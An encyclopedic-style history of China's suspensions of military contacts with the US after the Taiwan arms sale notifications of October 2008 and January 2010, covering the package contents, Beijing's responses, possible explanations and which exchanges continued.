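# Chinese suspensions of military exchanges after US arms sales to Taiwan, 2008–2010

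## Taiwan arms sales and US–China military contacts before October 2008

On 3 October 2008, President George W. Bush's administration notified Congress of proposed arms sales to Taiwan worth about $6.5 billion. The Chinese government, which claims Taiwan as part of China, responded by cancelling some of its meetings and exchanges with the US armed forces. On 29 January 2010, Barack Obama's administration notified Congress of another $6.4 billion in proposed sales, and China again suspended military contacts. Officials and analysts call these decisions freezes or suspensions, though they usually cover only some contacts between the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party.

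The dispute behind both suspensions was nearly thirty years old by October 2008. The United States and China did not resolve the question of arms sales to Taiwan when they established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. They later reached an agreement on the sales, but have disagreed since then about what it means.

### Why Washington sells and Beijing objects

Recognising Beijing meant ending diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Some members of Congress portrayed this as a betrayal, and within months Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which became law on 10 April 1979. In section 3, the U.S. Congress (1979) committed the United States to supply the arms and services Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". The President and Congress are to decide the kind and quantity "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan", which leaves no room in law for China's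 objections. But the Act lists no weapons and sets no timetable, so a president can delay sales or refuse a particular aircraft and still claim to comply.

The Chinese government regards Taiwan as an internal affair and foreign arms sales to the island as an intrusion on Chinese sovereignty. During the negotiations on diplomatic relations, it warned that it would raise arms sales again afterwards. It did so, and on 17 August 1982 the two governments issued a joint communiqué on the subject. The full text is in *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)* (1982), from the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy in Taipei. In the sixth paragraph, the US government stated that it did not seek "a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan", that sales would not exceed, in quality or quantity, the level of the years since 1979, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, "leading, over a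 period of time, to a final resolution".

Chinese officials and state media read this as a plain promise to sell less. China Daily's fortieth-anniversary commentary, *Arms sales a clear breach of promise* (2022), uses 1979 sales of $192 million as the baseline for that promise. The sales of October 2008 were about 34 times that amount, without adjusting for inflation.

American officials read the same paragraph as conditional. It opens with the words "Having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides", which include China's "fundamental policy" of striving for peaceful reunification. Two days before the communiqué, the secretary of state advised President Ronald Reagan in *Taiwan Arms Issue* (Shultz 1982) that the text would let the United States keep supplying defensive equipment under the Taiwan Relations Act. On the day of the communiqué, Reagan wrote in an internal memorandum that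 the United States would reduce sales only as long as China kept to a peaceful solution, and that it would maintain Taiwan's defence capability relative to China's. On this reading, a Chinese military build-up justifies larger sales.

Both readings have some support in the text. "Having in mind" ties the American statements to the Chinese ones, but less strongly than "on condition that" would, and China never signed the document that makes the condition explicit. The lack of an end date favours Washington's reading. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, had asked for a commitment to stop all sales within a fixed period, and Reagan refused.

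In July 1982, a month before the communiqué, Reagan's envoy gave Taiwan's president a set of statements later known as the Six Assurances. According to cables published by the American Institute in Taiwan, the envoy said that the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing on them, or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. He also said that it would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing, change its position on Taiwan's sovereignty, or press Taiwan to negotiate.

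The assurance about consultation matters to the freezes because a president who gave up a sale in return for renewed military contacts would come close to breaking it. How close depends on the wording. The July cable has "we have not agreed to prior consultation on arms sales", which strictly describes the 1982 negotiations and is not a pledge about later ones. *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2023), a paper by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, points out these verb tenses. It also counts eight laws since 2017 in which Congress affirmed the assurances, apparently as a guide to future policy. The cables were still secret during both freezes, and the public had only a version that a State Department official had included in testimony in August 1982.

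### From request to delivery

A sale begins with a formal request from Taiwan. Until 2001, the two sides dealt with requests at yearly arms talks. After the last round, in April 2001, Bush chose to consider requests as they arrived, as the United States does for other buyers. American officials can decline to receive a request. Kan (2014) records in *Taiwan*, a history of the sales for the Congressional Research Service, that Taiwan had been trying since 2006 to submit a request for new F-16C/D fighters and that neither Bush nor Obama had accepted it. Once a request is received, the Pentagon, the State Department and the National Security Council staff decide whether to approve it and when to tell Congress.

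Taiwan needs funding in place before it can sign for a sale, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University. Securing that funding can take years. A special budget for submarines, patrol aircraft and missile defences shrank from $18 billion in 2004 to $9 billion in 2005 and never passed. Bush approved the patrol aircraft in April 2001, but Taiwan's legislature did not vote funds for them until June 2007. His administration notified Congress that September.

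Congress hears of a sale twice. The State Department first sends the foreign affairs committees a confidential, informal notice, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) traces to 1976. Members can raise objections at this stage without embarrassing the buyer. The President then sends Congress a formal notification, which for Taiwan must come at least 30 calendar days before the US government issues a Letter of Offer and Acceptance, the agreement between seller and buyer. This applies to major defence equipment worth $14 million or more and to other defence articles and services worth $50 million or more. Congress can use the 30 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, but it has never blocked a sale that way. The two sides then sign the letter, the Pentagon places contracts with manufacturers, and deliveries follow, often years later.

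Each notification covers one proposed sale. When a president sends several on one day, the press calls them an "arms package". Kan rejects that term for 2008 and 2010, arguing that the White House had merely let separate programmes accumulate.

China responds to an arms sale when the President notifies Congress, because the notification is the first public sign of a firm decision. Earlier steps are confidential or tentative. The notification lists the weapons and a maximum price, and the President sends it only after deciding to go ahead. The sale formally remains open for another 30 days, but Congress has never stopped one by resolution, so in practice the White House has made the decision on a known date. Later steps are spread over years and depend partly on companies.

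Figures in Kan's history fit this account. Taiwan received $4.3 billion of American arms and services in 2004–2007 and $2.9 billion in 2008–2011, while the value of new agreements rose from $1.0 billion to $6.5 billion. The two big freezes came in the later period, when new agreements were larger but deliveries were lower.

China has also protested contracts that carry out earlier sales. Romberg (2010) describes the reaction around the turn of 2010, when Raytheon won an order of $1.1 billion and Lockheed Martin one of $968 million, both under a sale notified in October 2008. Chinese commentators seem at first to have mistaken the orders for new sales by Obama, and the foreign ministry told the companies to stop. China suspended military contacts only after the new notifications at the end of January.

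### The military channels in September 2008

China could suspend six main channels of military contact, as well as port calls by US warships in Hong Kong and exchanges between military colleges (Kan 2014, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*).

| Channel | Who met | How often | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior visits | US defence secretary, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regional commanders; Chinese defence minister and top generals | Irregularly | Political signals, personal acquaintance, new agreements |
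| Defense Consultative Talks | US under secretary of defense for policy; a PLA deputy chief of general staff | Yearly in principle, from 1997 | Broad defence policy |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | US deputy assistant secretary of defense; head of the PLA's Foreign Affairs Office | From December 2006 | Policy disputes at working level |
| Maritime safety talks | Officers of US Pacific Command and the PLA Navy | Yearly in principle, from 1998 | Avoiding accidents between ships and aircraft |
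| Defence telephone link | Defence leaders and senior commanders | As needed, from 2008 | Crises and urgent practical matters |
| Search for missing US servicemen | The Pentagon's missing personnel office; the PLA Archives Department | Yearly meetings under a 2008 agreement | Tracing Americans lost in the Korean War |

Between 1994 and the end of 2007, US defence secretaries visited China five times and Chinese defence ministers visited the United States twice. The Defense Consultative Talks were nominally yearly, but the two sides held none in 1999, 2001 or 2003 and two in 2000, for a total of nine rounds from 1997 to 2007. A year without these talks is therefore weak evidence of a freeze unless one side says a freeze was the reason.

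The maritime safety talks were based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, which provided for meetings but set no rules for encounters at sea and no procedure for communicating in a crisis. The underlying dispute was over American reconnaissance within 200 nautical miles of China's coast, which China wanted to stop and the United States considered lawful. The talks stalled so badly that in 2005 the Pentagon and the PLA opened a separate policy dialogue to resolve the impasse. That dialogue became the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. The first joint exercise under the 1998 agreement, a search-and-rescue drill, did not take place until 2006.

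The United States formally proposed the telephone link in February 2004. The PLA agreed in principle when Defense Secretary Robert Gates visited in November 2007, and the two sides signed an agreement to set it up in February 2008. The head of Pacific Command, Admiral Timothy Keating, first used it operationally that May, to talk to a Chinese deputy chief of general staff about two US transport aircraft carrying relief supplies to earthquake victims in Sichuan.

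The search for missing servicemen was the most self-contained of the channels. Under agreements from February and April 2008, PLA researchers searched their Korean War archives and passed on what they were willing to release. The Pentagon paid up to $150,000 a year but had no direct access to the files.

The two militaries also disagreed about the purpose of these contacts. In a 1999 study for the Center for Naval Analyses, which Kan summarises, David Finkelstein and John Unangst found their approaches "diametrically opposed". American officers wanted to start with practical contacts at lower levels and build towards strategic agreement. PLA leaders wanted strategic agreement first and saw the military relationship as "a vehicle to pursue strategic political ends". Cancelling a visit over Taiwan is an ordinary use of the relationship in the Chinese view, but in the American view it damages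 a relationship that both sides need for safety.

### Who decides on the Chinese side

The Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body, commands the PLA. In 2008 its chairman was Hu Jintao, who was also party leader and president of China, and its vice chairmen were the country's most senior generals. The defence minister ranks below them. He has no operational command and deals mainly with foreign militaries, so he has less authority than the American defence secretary. An announcement by the defence ministry is therefore poor evidence that the minister made the decision.

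It is less clear how closely the PLA and the foreign ministry coordinated. In April 2006 Hu and Bush discussed starting a dialogue on nuclear strategy, but the commander of China's missile forces never scheduled the visit to the United States that was to begin it. When the PLA destroyed a satellite in a test in January 2007, the foreign ministry kept silent for 12 days. Kan considers poor coordination and a deliberate division of labour as possible explanations, and holds that the commission's chairman remained in ultimate control either way.

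### Earlier breaks

Suspending military contacts was an old practice by 2008, and the United States had used it as well.

- **1989:** The United States suspended contacts and arms sales to China after the Tiananmen crackdown in June, and resumed contacts only in late 1993.
- **1995–96:** China cut short its air force commander's American tour in May 1995, in protest at a US visa for Taiwan's president, and contacts suffered through the missile crisis that followed.
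- **1999:** China broke off high-level military exchanges after NATO aircraft mistakenly bombed its embassy in Belgrade.
- **2001:** The United States restricted contacts to case-by-case approval after a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy reconnaissance aircraft and China detained the crew for 11 days.

None of these four breaks followed an arms sale to Taiwan. The closest precedent for the October 2008 suspension came in late 2007. The Bush administration notified Congress of sales to Taiwan that September and November. China refused to hold the maritime safety talks due in October, and in November it refused to let two US minesweepers in distress and the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* enter Hong Kong, where the carrier's crew had planned to meet their families for Thanksgiving. Kan treats the refusals as a protest against the sales, though Bush had also angered Beijing in October by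 appearing in public with the Dalai Lama.

Other contacts continued during the same weeks. The PLA agreed to the telephone link in November, the Defense Consultative Talks met in December, and the maritime safety talks resumed at Qingdao in February 2008. Congress received no further notification of an arms sale to Taiwan until 3 October.

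## What set off the two freezes

### What the packages contained

Taiwan had not stopped buying arms during the gap in congressional notifications between November 2007 and October 2008. The Pentagon began sending finished cases to the State Department at the end of 2007, but the State Department held them until eight had accumulated, then released six on 3 October 2008. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *Taiwan Congressional Notifications Released* (2008), a statement by a trade association that favours the sales, suggests that the Bush administration had built the package around a dollar figure. The administration held back 60 Black Hawk helicopters, which it expected the next president to approve without much argument. It also cut the Patriot missile-defence order and left out a design study for diesel-electric submarines.

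Black Hawk helicopters and further Patriot equipment, which the first package had omitted, made up 92 per cent of the second package's value. The contents below are taken from the Pentagon's notices, which are filed under the name of Taiwan's mission in Washington. These are the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States* (2008) and its notices of January 2010.

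| Notified | Item | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2008 | 330 Patriot PAC-3 interceptor missiles, with radars and launchers | $3.1 billion |
| | 30 Apache attack helicopters, with 1,000 Hellfire missiles | $2.532 billion |
| | Spare parts for fighters and transport aircraft | $334 million |
| | Upgrade of four E-2T radar aircraft | $250 million |
| | 32 submarine-launched Harpoon anti-ship missiles and 2 exercise missiles | $200 million |
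| | 182 Javelin anti-tank missiles and 20 launch units | $47 million |
| | **Total** | **$6.463 billion** |
| 29 January 2010 | 60 Black Hawk transport helicopters | $3.1 billion |
| | 114 Patriot PAC-3 missiles and 3 radars | $2.81 billion |
| | 60 data-link terminals, 25 of them for ships | $340 million |
| | 2 refurbished Osprey-class minehunters | $105 million |
| | 12 Harpoon telemetry missiles, used in test firings | $37 million |
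| | **Total** | **$6.392 billion** |

Neither package included F-16C/D fighters or the submarine design study. The 2010 package was, if anything, the milder of the two. It had transport helicopters, minehunters and Harpoon missiles for training, while the 2008 package had attack helicopters and live anti-ship missiles. Some press accounts obscured this difference, such as the Washington Times (2010), which described the Harpoons as advanced anti-ship cruise missiles. If China had been responding only to the contents, its response in 2010 should have been no stronger than in 2008.

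### October 2008: the news comes from Washington

Congress received the first package on a Friday. The next day, Vice Foreign Minister He Yafei summoned the US chargé d'affaires in Beijing to protest. The foreign and defence ministries issued statements, as did the foreign affairs committees of China's legislature and its top advisory body. According to China Daily's *China denounces US proposed arms sale to Taiwan* (2008), the foreign ministry's spokesman accused the United States of interfering in China's internal affairs and breaking the three US–China joint communiqués, above all that of August 1982. He added that the sale endangered China's security and disturbed the improvement in relations between Beijing and Taipei, which had begun after Ma Ying-jeou became Taiwan's president in May. Both ministries reserved the right to do more, but neither announced any cancellations.

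The Pentagon broke the news of the 2008 freeze on Monday 6 October. Its spokesman, Major Stewart Upton, said China had "canceled or postponed several upcoming military-to-military exchanges" and complained of Beijing's "continued politicization" of the military relationship. China also cancelled diplomatic contacts, according to an Associated Press report excerpted in China Digital Times' *China Cancels Military Contacts With US In Protest*. These included meetings on stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which China put off indefinitely, according to AsiaNews (2008).

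On October 7, 2008, Chinese officials came close to confirming the freeze. Qin Gang, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the sale had "created obstacles to exchanges and cooperation". When a reporter asked how long the effects would last, he referred the question to the defence ministry, according to US Embassy Beijing's *October 7 MFA Press Briefing* (2008). AFP's *US arms sales threaten peace in Taiwan Strait* (2008) treated Qin's words as confirmation but noted that he could not name any cancelled event. The defence ministry's spokesman would not comment directly on the American reports. He said only that the sale had "severely hampered" military exchanges, including high-level communication (Li and Li, *US decision to sell arms hurts trust*, 2008). This wording presented the freeze as a consequence of the American decision without committing Beijing to a particular scope or length.

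China had reacted much less strongly to most earlier sales. In *China-US Relations*, a National University of Singapore brief, Lye and Bo (2010) list eleven dates between June 2002 and November 2007 on which Congress received notifications of arms sales to Taiwan. They found no apparent public response from Beijing to seven of them. After a $1.78 billion radar sale in March 2004, China only asked for clarification. The list leaves out the ship visits and talks that China refused in late 2007, but its reaction in October 2008 was still much stronger. The package that month was worth more than three times as much as any other sale on the list.

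The Business Council partly blames the American habit of holding back notifications and releasing them in one batch. It argues that the batch release made the sales more politically damaging, and that the long silence beforehand made the process look open to Chinese pressure. The council's members had an interest in this argument because they stood to gain from quicker sales. There is also some evidence against it, since the notifications of late 2007 went to Congress separately and China still responded by refusing port calls to the US Navy. But $6.5 billion in sales announced on one day was certainly harder for Beijing to ignore than six smaller sales spread across a year.

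### The approach to January 2010

Obama did not notify Congress of any arms sales to Taiwan in his first year, and some Chinese commentators concluded that he would treat the issue differently from Bush. His visit to Beijing in November 2009 strengthened that impression. In the Joint Statement of 17 November, both governments agreed that "respecting each other's core interests is extremely important". Taiwan fell within the definition of core interests that Dai Bingguo, China's senior foreign policy official, had given that July: China's political system and national security, its sovereignty and territorial integrity, and its continued economic and social development.

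American officials maintained that the negotiators had drafted the passage with only Tibet and Xinjiang in mind. Romberg accepts that this may be accurate but finds it hard to argue that the principle should not apply to Taiwan, because the passage directly follows the paragraph on Taiwan. He has less sympathy for the Chinese complaint that Obama broke his word. During the same visit, Obama told Hu Jintao that he would supply Taiwan with arms and meet the Dalai Lama, Tibet's exiled spiritual leader, whom Beijing regards as a separatist. The Chinese leadership therefore signed the statement knowing that both were coming. In October, a journal from the foreign ministry's own publishing house had also published a prediction that Obama would "certainly not abandon arms sales to Taiwan".

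The public quarrel began at the turn of the year with the orders placed with Raytheon and Lockheed Martin for Patriot systems. On 5 January the foreign ministry called on Washington to cancel its arms sales, and China Daily's *US arms sale to Taiwan fumes Beijing* (2010) already mentioned the expected new package and the planned meeting with the Dalai Lama. Within days the defence ministry's spokesman, Huang Xueping, said China reserved the right to take "further actions", according to UPI (2010). He Yafei then gave an interview, which China Daily (2010) counted as the sixth official protest in a week.

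Two serving officers went further. Rear Admiral Yang Yi wanted China to "seize the initiative" and punish the companies involved until their losses exceeded their profits from Taiwan. Major General Luo Yuan said the Patriots mattered little militarily because Taiwan had only one layer of missile defence and no early warning of ballistic missiles. He objected on political grounds, and called for China to "settle accounts" over the 1982 communiqué by penalising firms, withholding cooperation on issues that mattered to Washington, and suspending some, but not all, military exchanges. Romberg observes that Beijing's measures at the end of the month followed Luo's proposals almost as if they were a "game book". Luo may have influenced the decision or known what officials were already considering. State media carried both officers' views, so the authorities at least tolerated them.

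On 26 January, three days before the notification, the foreign ministry repeated its opposition and cited the Joint Statement alongside the three communiqués, as Scoop's *January 26, 2010 MFA Press Briefing* (2010) records. Citing the statement, which officials could not have done in 2008, soon became routine.

Diplomacy over Iran may explain the timing of Obama's decision. Douglas Paal, a former head of the American Institute in Taiwan, believed the administration had held back the arms package hoping to win Chinese support for tougher United Nations sanctions. In mid-January China sent a junior diplomat to a meeting of foreign ministers on Iran. In Paal's account, that showed Washington it would gain nothing by waiting. He conceded that no official would admit this.

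### 30 January 2010: Beijing makes its own announcement

The United States told Chinese officials of the sale on 29 January, shortly before it told Congress. Senior American officials half expected a freeze. According to Kaufman (2010), in *Pending Arms Sale Designed to Meet Taiwan’s Self-Defense Needs*, they told reporters that China had not said what it would do, and that they had been giving it reasons not to cut military exchanges again.

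China had prepared its reply. Romberg writes that He Yafei protested to the American ambassador, Jon Huntsman, within 17 hours of the announcement in Washington. The protest probably came much sooner, because China Daily's *FM* (2010), which reports it, is time-stamped 8:41 on Saturday morning in Beijing, or 19:41 on Friday in Washington. He Yafei expressed "strong indignation" and warned of "repercussions that neither side wishes to see".

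The measures followed the same day. The foreign ministry announced four:

- China would postpone some military exchanges.
- It would postpone a coming round of vice-ministerial talks on strategic security, arms control and non-proliferation.
- It would impose sanctions on the American companies involved in the sales.
- Cooperation on international and regional issues would "inevitably" suffer.

The defence ministry separately announced that it was suspending planned visits between the two armed forces. *China suspends military visits with US* (Li, Hou and Xie, 2010) adds that Major General Qian Lihua, head of the ministry's foreign affairs office, summoned the American military attaché. To justify the decision, Huang cited the communiqués, as his predecessor had in 2008, but also the Joint Statement and China's "core interests". The Pentagon learned of this from the media, and its press secretary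 said on Sunday that it had still received no formal notice.

### How much sharper was the second response?

Lye and Bo called the 2010 response "unusually vehement" and said an unprecedented number of Chinese institutions took part. Paal (2010), however, thought the foreign ministry had essentially repeated its October 2008 protest in somewhat more emotional language, and that American newspapers were reading too much into it. He made this assessment in *China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

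| | October 2008 | January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| First formal protest | Next day, to the chargé d'affaires | Within 17 hours, to the ambassador |
| Chinese bodies that spoke | Both ministries; committees of the legislature and the advisory body | The same institutions, plus the foreign minister and the Taiwan Affairs Office |
| First public word of the freeze | Pentagon, after three days | Chinese ministries, the next day |
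| Arms control or non-proliferation talks | Postponed | Postponed |
| American companies | No public threat | Threat of sanctions |
| Other cooperation | Offered on the financial crisis and North Korea | "Inevitably" affected |

Paal has the stronger case on most points. Four of the institutions that Lye and Bo counted had also protested in 2008, and the wording had hardly changed. On 7 October 2008, Chinese spokesmen said that the sale "gravely jeopardized" China's national security. In 2010, the foreign ministry accused Washington of "seriously" threatening it. Paal took the adverb to be new, but the 2008 statement had already used a similar one. Both quotations are English versions of Chinese statements, and a difference of one adverb is weak evidence in any case.

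Paal also thought the 2010 suspension was narrower than the 2008 one, which he said covered all military exchanges. That part of his argument is weaker because the Pentagon mentioned only "several" exchanges in 2008.

Beijing publicized the two freezes differently. In 2008 it left the Pentagon to announce the freeze and described the damage in general terms. In 2010 it published a list of measures within a day. Unlike in 2008, it also threatened companies and warned about cooperation on other issues. Days later the foreign ministry's spokesman softened the tone and asked the United States to meet China halfway.

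### Explaining the difference

Romberg discusses four explanations for China's tougher stance. Two circulated widely at the time: that China pushed harder because it now could, and that it wanted to deter a future sale of F-16s. He accepts that both may have played a part but prefers two others, deep mutual suspicion between the governments and the Chinese leadership's fear of public opinion. Any of the four could help explain why China protested, but only a cause that had changed since October 2008 could explain why it protested more loudly in 2010.

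Mutual suspicion had changed little. Chinese leaders had long believed that Washington used Taiwan to hold China back, and US Embassy Beijing's *Cross-Strait Relations Unaffected by U.S. Arms Sales, Observers Say* (October 2008) reports the same belief. It also records one Chinese scholar's estimate that his colleagues were evenly divided over whether the United States welcomed or opposed better relations between Beijing and Taipei.

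The F-16 explanation also has trouble accounting for the difference between the two freezes. The US-Taiwan Business Council (2010) argued that China could not undo the sales already notified and was trying to discourage the next decision. It cited Hu's objection to "sophisticated weapons" when he met Obama in November. That reading is plausible, but Romberg had explained the first freeze the same way. His Hoover Institution essay, written before Obama took office, described the 2008 outburst as more a warning about future sales, especially of F-16s, than a sign that Beijing meant to disrupt relations. Concern about F-16s could explain the difference only if Chinese leaders thought a decision on them was closer in 2010.

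China's confidence had grown. The financial crisis was at its worst in the autumn of 2008, and by early 2010 China had come through it better than the United States had. Lye and Bo thought that Beijing now expected more respect, particularly on core interests. Hardline commentators argued that the United States, with a financial crisis, two wars and two nuclear disputes on its hands, would be easier to push around. Yet greater confidence does not by itself explain the government's response, which was selective. Lye and Bo note that it barely reacted when American officials criticised it in the same month over a cyber attack on Google and over Iran. It also carried out the familiar measures but left the new ones vague.

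Public opinion fits the timing better. By the end of January, Chinese readers had seen a month of official protests and calls for punishment from military officers, and the Dalai Lama's coming visit added to the pressure. Obama did not receive him until 18 February, so the meeting cannot have set off the freeze, but officials knew it was planned when they chose their response. After that month, repeating the response of October 2008 would have looked like a retreat. Romberg is sceptical of officials who suggested that popular anger left them no choice. They had known since November that the arms sale and the visit were coming, and they controlled the state media. They could have prepared the public for a disappointment, but they let the anger grow.

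The most likely explanation combines the last two, with a more confident leadership allowing expectations to rise during January and then meeting them mainly with words. This fits both Paal's and Romberg's evidence, because it would produce a more forceful announcement with little change in the actual measures. However, the minutes of the Chinese decisions remain secret, and all these explanations rest on public statements, private conversations and timing.

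### The threat to American companies

The threat of sanctions was the clearest new element, and the foreign ministry repeated it on 2 February. *U.S.-Taiwan Arms Deal Angers China*, by Ashby and Abramson, quotes the ministry's spokesman as saying, "China will impose sanctions on those companies." He did not name the companies or specify penalties or dates.

Many of the likely targets had little business in China to lose. The United States had barred military sales to China since 1989, and by one report neither Raytheon nor Lockheed Martin, the makers of the Patriot system, had won a substantial Chinese contract in more than five years. Boeing was the important exception, because a subsidiary made the Harpoon missiles and the parent company sold airliners to China. United Technologies also had Chinese business at risk. It made the Black Hawks through Sikorsky and owned the lift manufacturer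 Otis, which had a large business in China.

Beijing does not appear to have carried out the threat. It published no list of companies or penalties, and China kept doing business with Boeing, the most exposed firm. When Hu visited Washington in January 2011, the White House announced that China had approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft for about $19 billion. Unannounced penalties are harder to rule out. Paal wrote that China had already put Boeing "in the penalty box" over earlier arms sales, and Larry Wortzel, a former American military attaché in Beijing, told The Washington Times that China had moved some aircraft orders to Airbus. But an airline can choose Airbus for many reasons, so such a penalty is almost impossible to prove.

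China had no dedicated sanctions law to apply in 2010. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on Countermeasures Against U.S. Arms Sales* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced measures against 20 companies and 10 executives under such a law. In *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale still expected the effect to be "largely symbolic".

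### Why Beijing reached for military contacts

Most forms of retaliation risked harming China too. Real sanctions on Boeing, for example, would have hurt Chinese airlines, and Wortzel thought they would probably have provoked a response from Washington. Cancelling a general's visit did no such commercial harm.

Punishing Taiwan would have been worse for Beijing, because relations with Ma's government were going well. Contacts of the US embassy said in October 2008 that the leadership had decided to blame Washington, not Taipei. China's chief negotiator with Taiwan went ahead with his planned visit to the island from 3 to 7 November, and the sale did not come up at the Taiwan Affairs Office's first regular briefing after the notification. Most of the embassy's contacts also thought it very unlikely that the PLA would receive more money or place more missiles opposite Taiwan in response, since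 new deployments would damage relations with the island. Beijing also did not want to endanger its work with Washington on larger problems. At the briefing where Qin spoke of "obstacles" to exchanges, he also offered cooperation on the financial crisis and spoke hopefully about the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme.

Military contacts were also an attractive target because the Americans seemed to want them more than China did. Robert Gates, defence secretary under both Bush and Obama, made engagement with the PLA part of his policy and wanted to end the "fits and starts" of earlier years. When China cancelled exchanges, the Pentagon publicly expressed regret, so Beijing could see that the cancellations had an effect. In January 2010, according to Paal's summary, Luo advised keeping the exchanges that China valued and cancelling those that the United States valued.

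A freeze also satisfied those in China who most wanted a response. One scholar told the embassy that the PLA felt the most pressure from the arms sales, and suspending its dealings with the Pentagon let it show anger without changing its forces. Another scholar, quoted in a separate cable from US Embassy Beijing (2008), described the whole reaction as "largely symbolic" and expected the United States to keep selling arms to Taiwan for at least another twenty years.

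Suspending military exchanges had a small downside for Beijing. Paal suspected that Beijing had learned from the first freeze that it lost control over exchanges by stopping them all, and that restarting them was harder than it liked. That may be why the foreign ministry was careful in January 2010 to say that it was postponing only "some" exchanges.

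## Which contacts stopped and which continued

In both freezes China stopped senior visits, port calls and other planned exchanges but continued its work with the Pentagon on missing American servicemen. The maritime safety talks were held late both times. The table below sorts the contacts by type and draws mainly on Kan's dated record for the Congressional Research Service and the lists of contacts in the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2010). The first period ends with the policy talks of 27–28 February 2009, which reopened contacts, and the second with a preparatory meeting in late September 2010.

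| Type of contact | October 2008 – February 2009 | February – September 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level visits | Cancelled: a senior Chinese general's trip to Washington | Delayed to 2011: visits by Gates, Mullen and Chen Bingde |
| US Navy port calls | Cancelled | Planned mainland visit not held |
| Defence policy talks | Senior round late, lower round on time | Downgraded: one "working-level" meeting, in September |
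| Maritime safety talks | Late: none from February 2008 to August 2009 | Delayed from spring to October |
| Anti-piracy coordination | Began during the freeze | No recorded break |
| Disaster relief | Cancelled: at least one exchange | Unclear |
| Search for missing servicemen | Untouched | Untouched |
| Multilateral military meetings | Untouched | Untouched |
| Defence telephone link | No recorded use | No recorded use |
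| Civilian-led security talks | Non-proliferation meetings postponed | Vice-ministerial talks postponed; Strategic and Economic Dialogue held |

### October 2008 to February 2009

When the Pentagon announced the first freeze, its spokesman could not immediately say which events China had called off. Pessin reported for Voice of America that the cancellations and postponements applied to senior visits and disaster-relief exchanges up to the end of November. *US-Taiwan arms plan highlights tensions with China*, an article from the same week, lists a senior general's visit to Washington, low-level diplomatic exchanges and an indefinite ban on port calls by American warships. *China cancels US military contact* also mentions the non-proliferation meetings.

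China therefore began by calling off about eight weeks of scheduled contacts. Its position hardened in November, when Qian Lihua of the defence ministry's foreign affairs office said that a return to "normal relations" would require the United States to cancel the planned sales and end its exchanges with Taiwan's military. The Washington Times (2008) took this to mean that visits and port calls would not resume until the United States met both conditions.

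The search for missing servicemen continued during the freeze. The PLA's first report on its archive research covers October 2008, when the freeze began, to April 2009. In January 2009 the two sides held working-level talks on missing personnel and negotiated over compensation. In April Charles Ray, the Pentagon official responsible for missing personnel, visited Beijing and Liaoning province and toured the PLA's archives. The January talks are better evidence that the search continued, because the freeze was already lifting by April. In mid-2009, after the United States had paid $150,000, the PLA handed over only 25 pages of summaries and none of the documents themselves.

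Cooperation against piracy started during the freeze. The PLA Navy began its first long-distance operation, in the Gulf of Aden, in December 2008, and in January 2009 it was coordinating with the US Navy off Somalia. Many other navies patrolled the same waters, which made this contact easier to keep separate from the dispute over Taiwan. The Pentagon called it a positive experience of cooperation to build on, but the PLA called its patrols "escort missions", and its defence white paper of March 2011 did not mention the US Navy when discussing contacts with foreign navies.

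Some smaller contacts also continued. The Pentagon's list for February 2009 includes observers at Cobra Gold, a multinational exercise in Thailand, and a visit to China by the superintendent of West Point, the US Army's academy. Both almost certainly came before the policy talks that reopened contacts, since those talks took place on the last two days of the month.

The effect on the regular policy talks is harder to judge. No Defense Consultative Talks took place between the rounds of December 2007 and June 2009, but these talks had also skipped some earlier years, and neither side appears to have blamed the arms sale for this gap. The lower-level Defense Policy Coordination Talks took place in February 2008 and February 2009, as they would have without a freeze.

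### February to September 2010

China had more planned contacts to cancel in 2010. In October 2009 Gates and General Xu Caihou, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, had agreed a programme for the coming year. It included visits by Gates, by Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and by General Chen Bingde, the PLA's chief of general staff. The Pentagon later approved more than sixty contacts in principle for 2010, though some would no doubt have fallen through even without a suspension. About forty had taken place in 2009.

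All three top-level visits were delayed until 2011. The Pentagon had expected Chen to visit the United States in the first quarter of 2010 and Gates to visit China in the second, with no date set for Mullen. Gates went to Beijing in January 2011. Chen visited the United States in May, more than a year later than expected, and Mullen went to China in July.

A US Navy visit to a Chinese port, planned for the second quarter, did not happen either. The cruiser USS *Shiloh* made the next such visit in 2013, at Zhanjiang, and Kan describes it as the first since 2006. The gap began well before the first freeze, so the arms sales can explain only part of it.

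The missing-servicemen visit took place when the Pentagon had planned it, in the middle of the freeze. Bob Newberry, Ray's successor, was in Beijing from 23 to 30 April 2010. The PLA's second archive report covers September 2009 to August 2010, which includes most of the suspension. The first two reports are separated by a gap of about five months in 2009, when military contacts were otherwise open.

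China treated the civilian-led talks less consistently. It postponed the vice-ministerial security talks, but in May it hosted the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the cabinet-level forum that the two presidents had created in 2009. The American delegation included Admiral Robert Willard, head of Pacific Command, and Wallace Gregson, the assistant secretary of defense for Asia. They met General Ma Xiaotian, a deputy chief of general staff, and Rear Admiral Guan Youfei of the foreign affairs office. The Chinese officers complained about arms sales, American reconnaissance and the US law that restricts military contacts. They also declined briefings on the Pentagon's latest reviews of defense strategy and nuclear policy.

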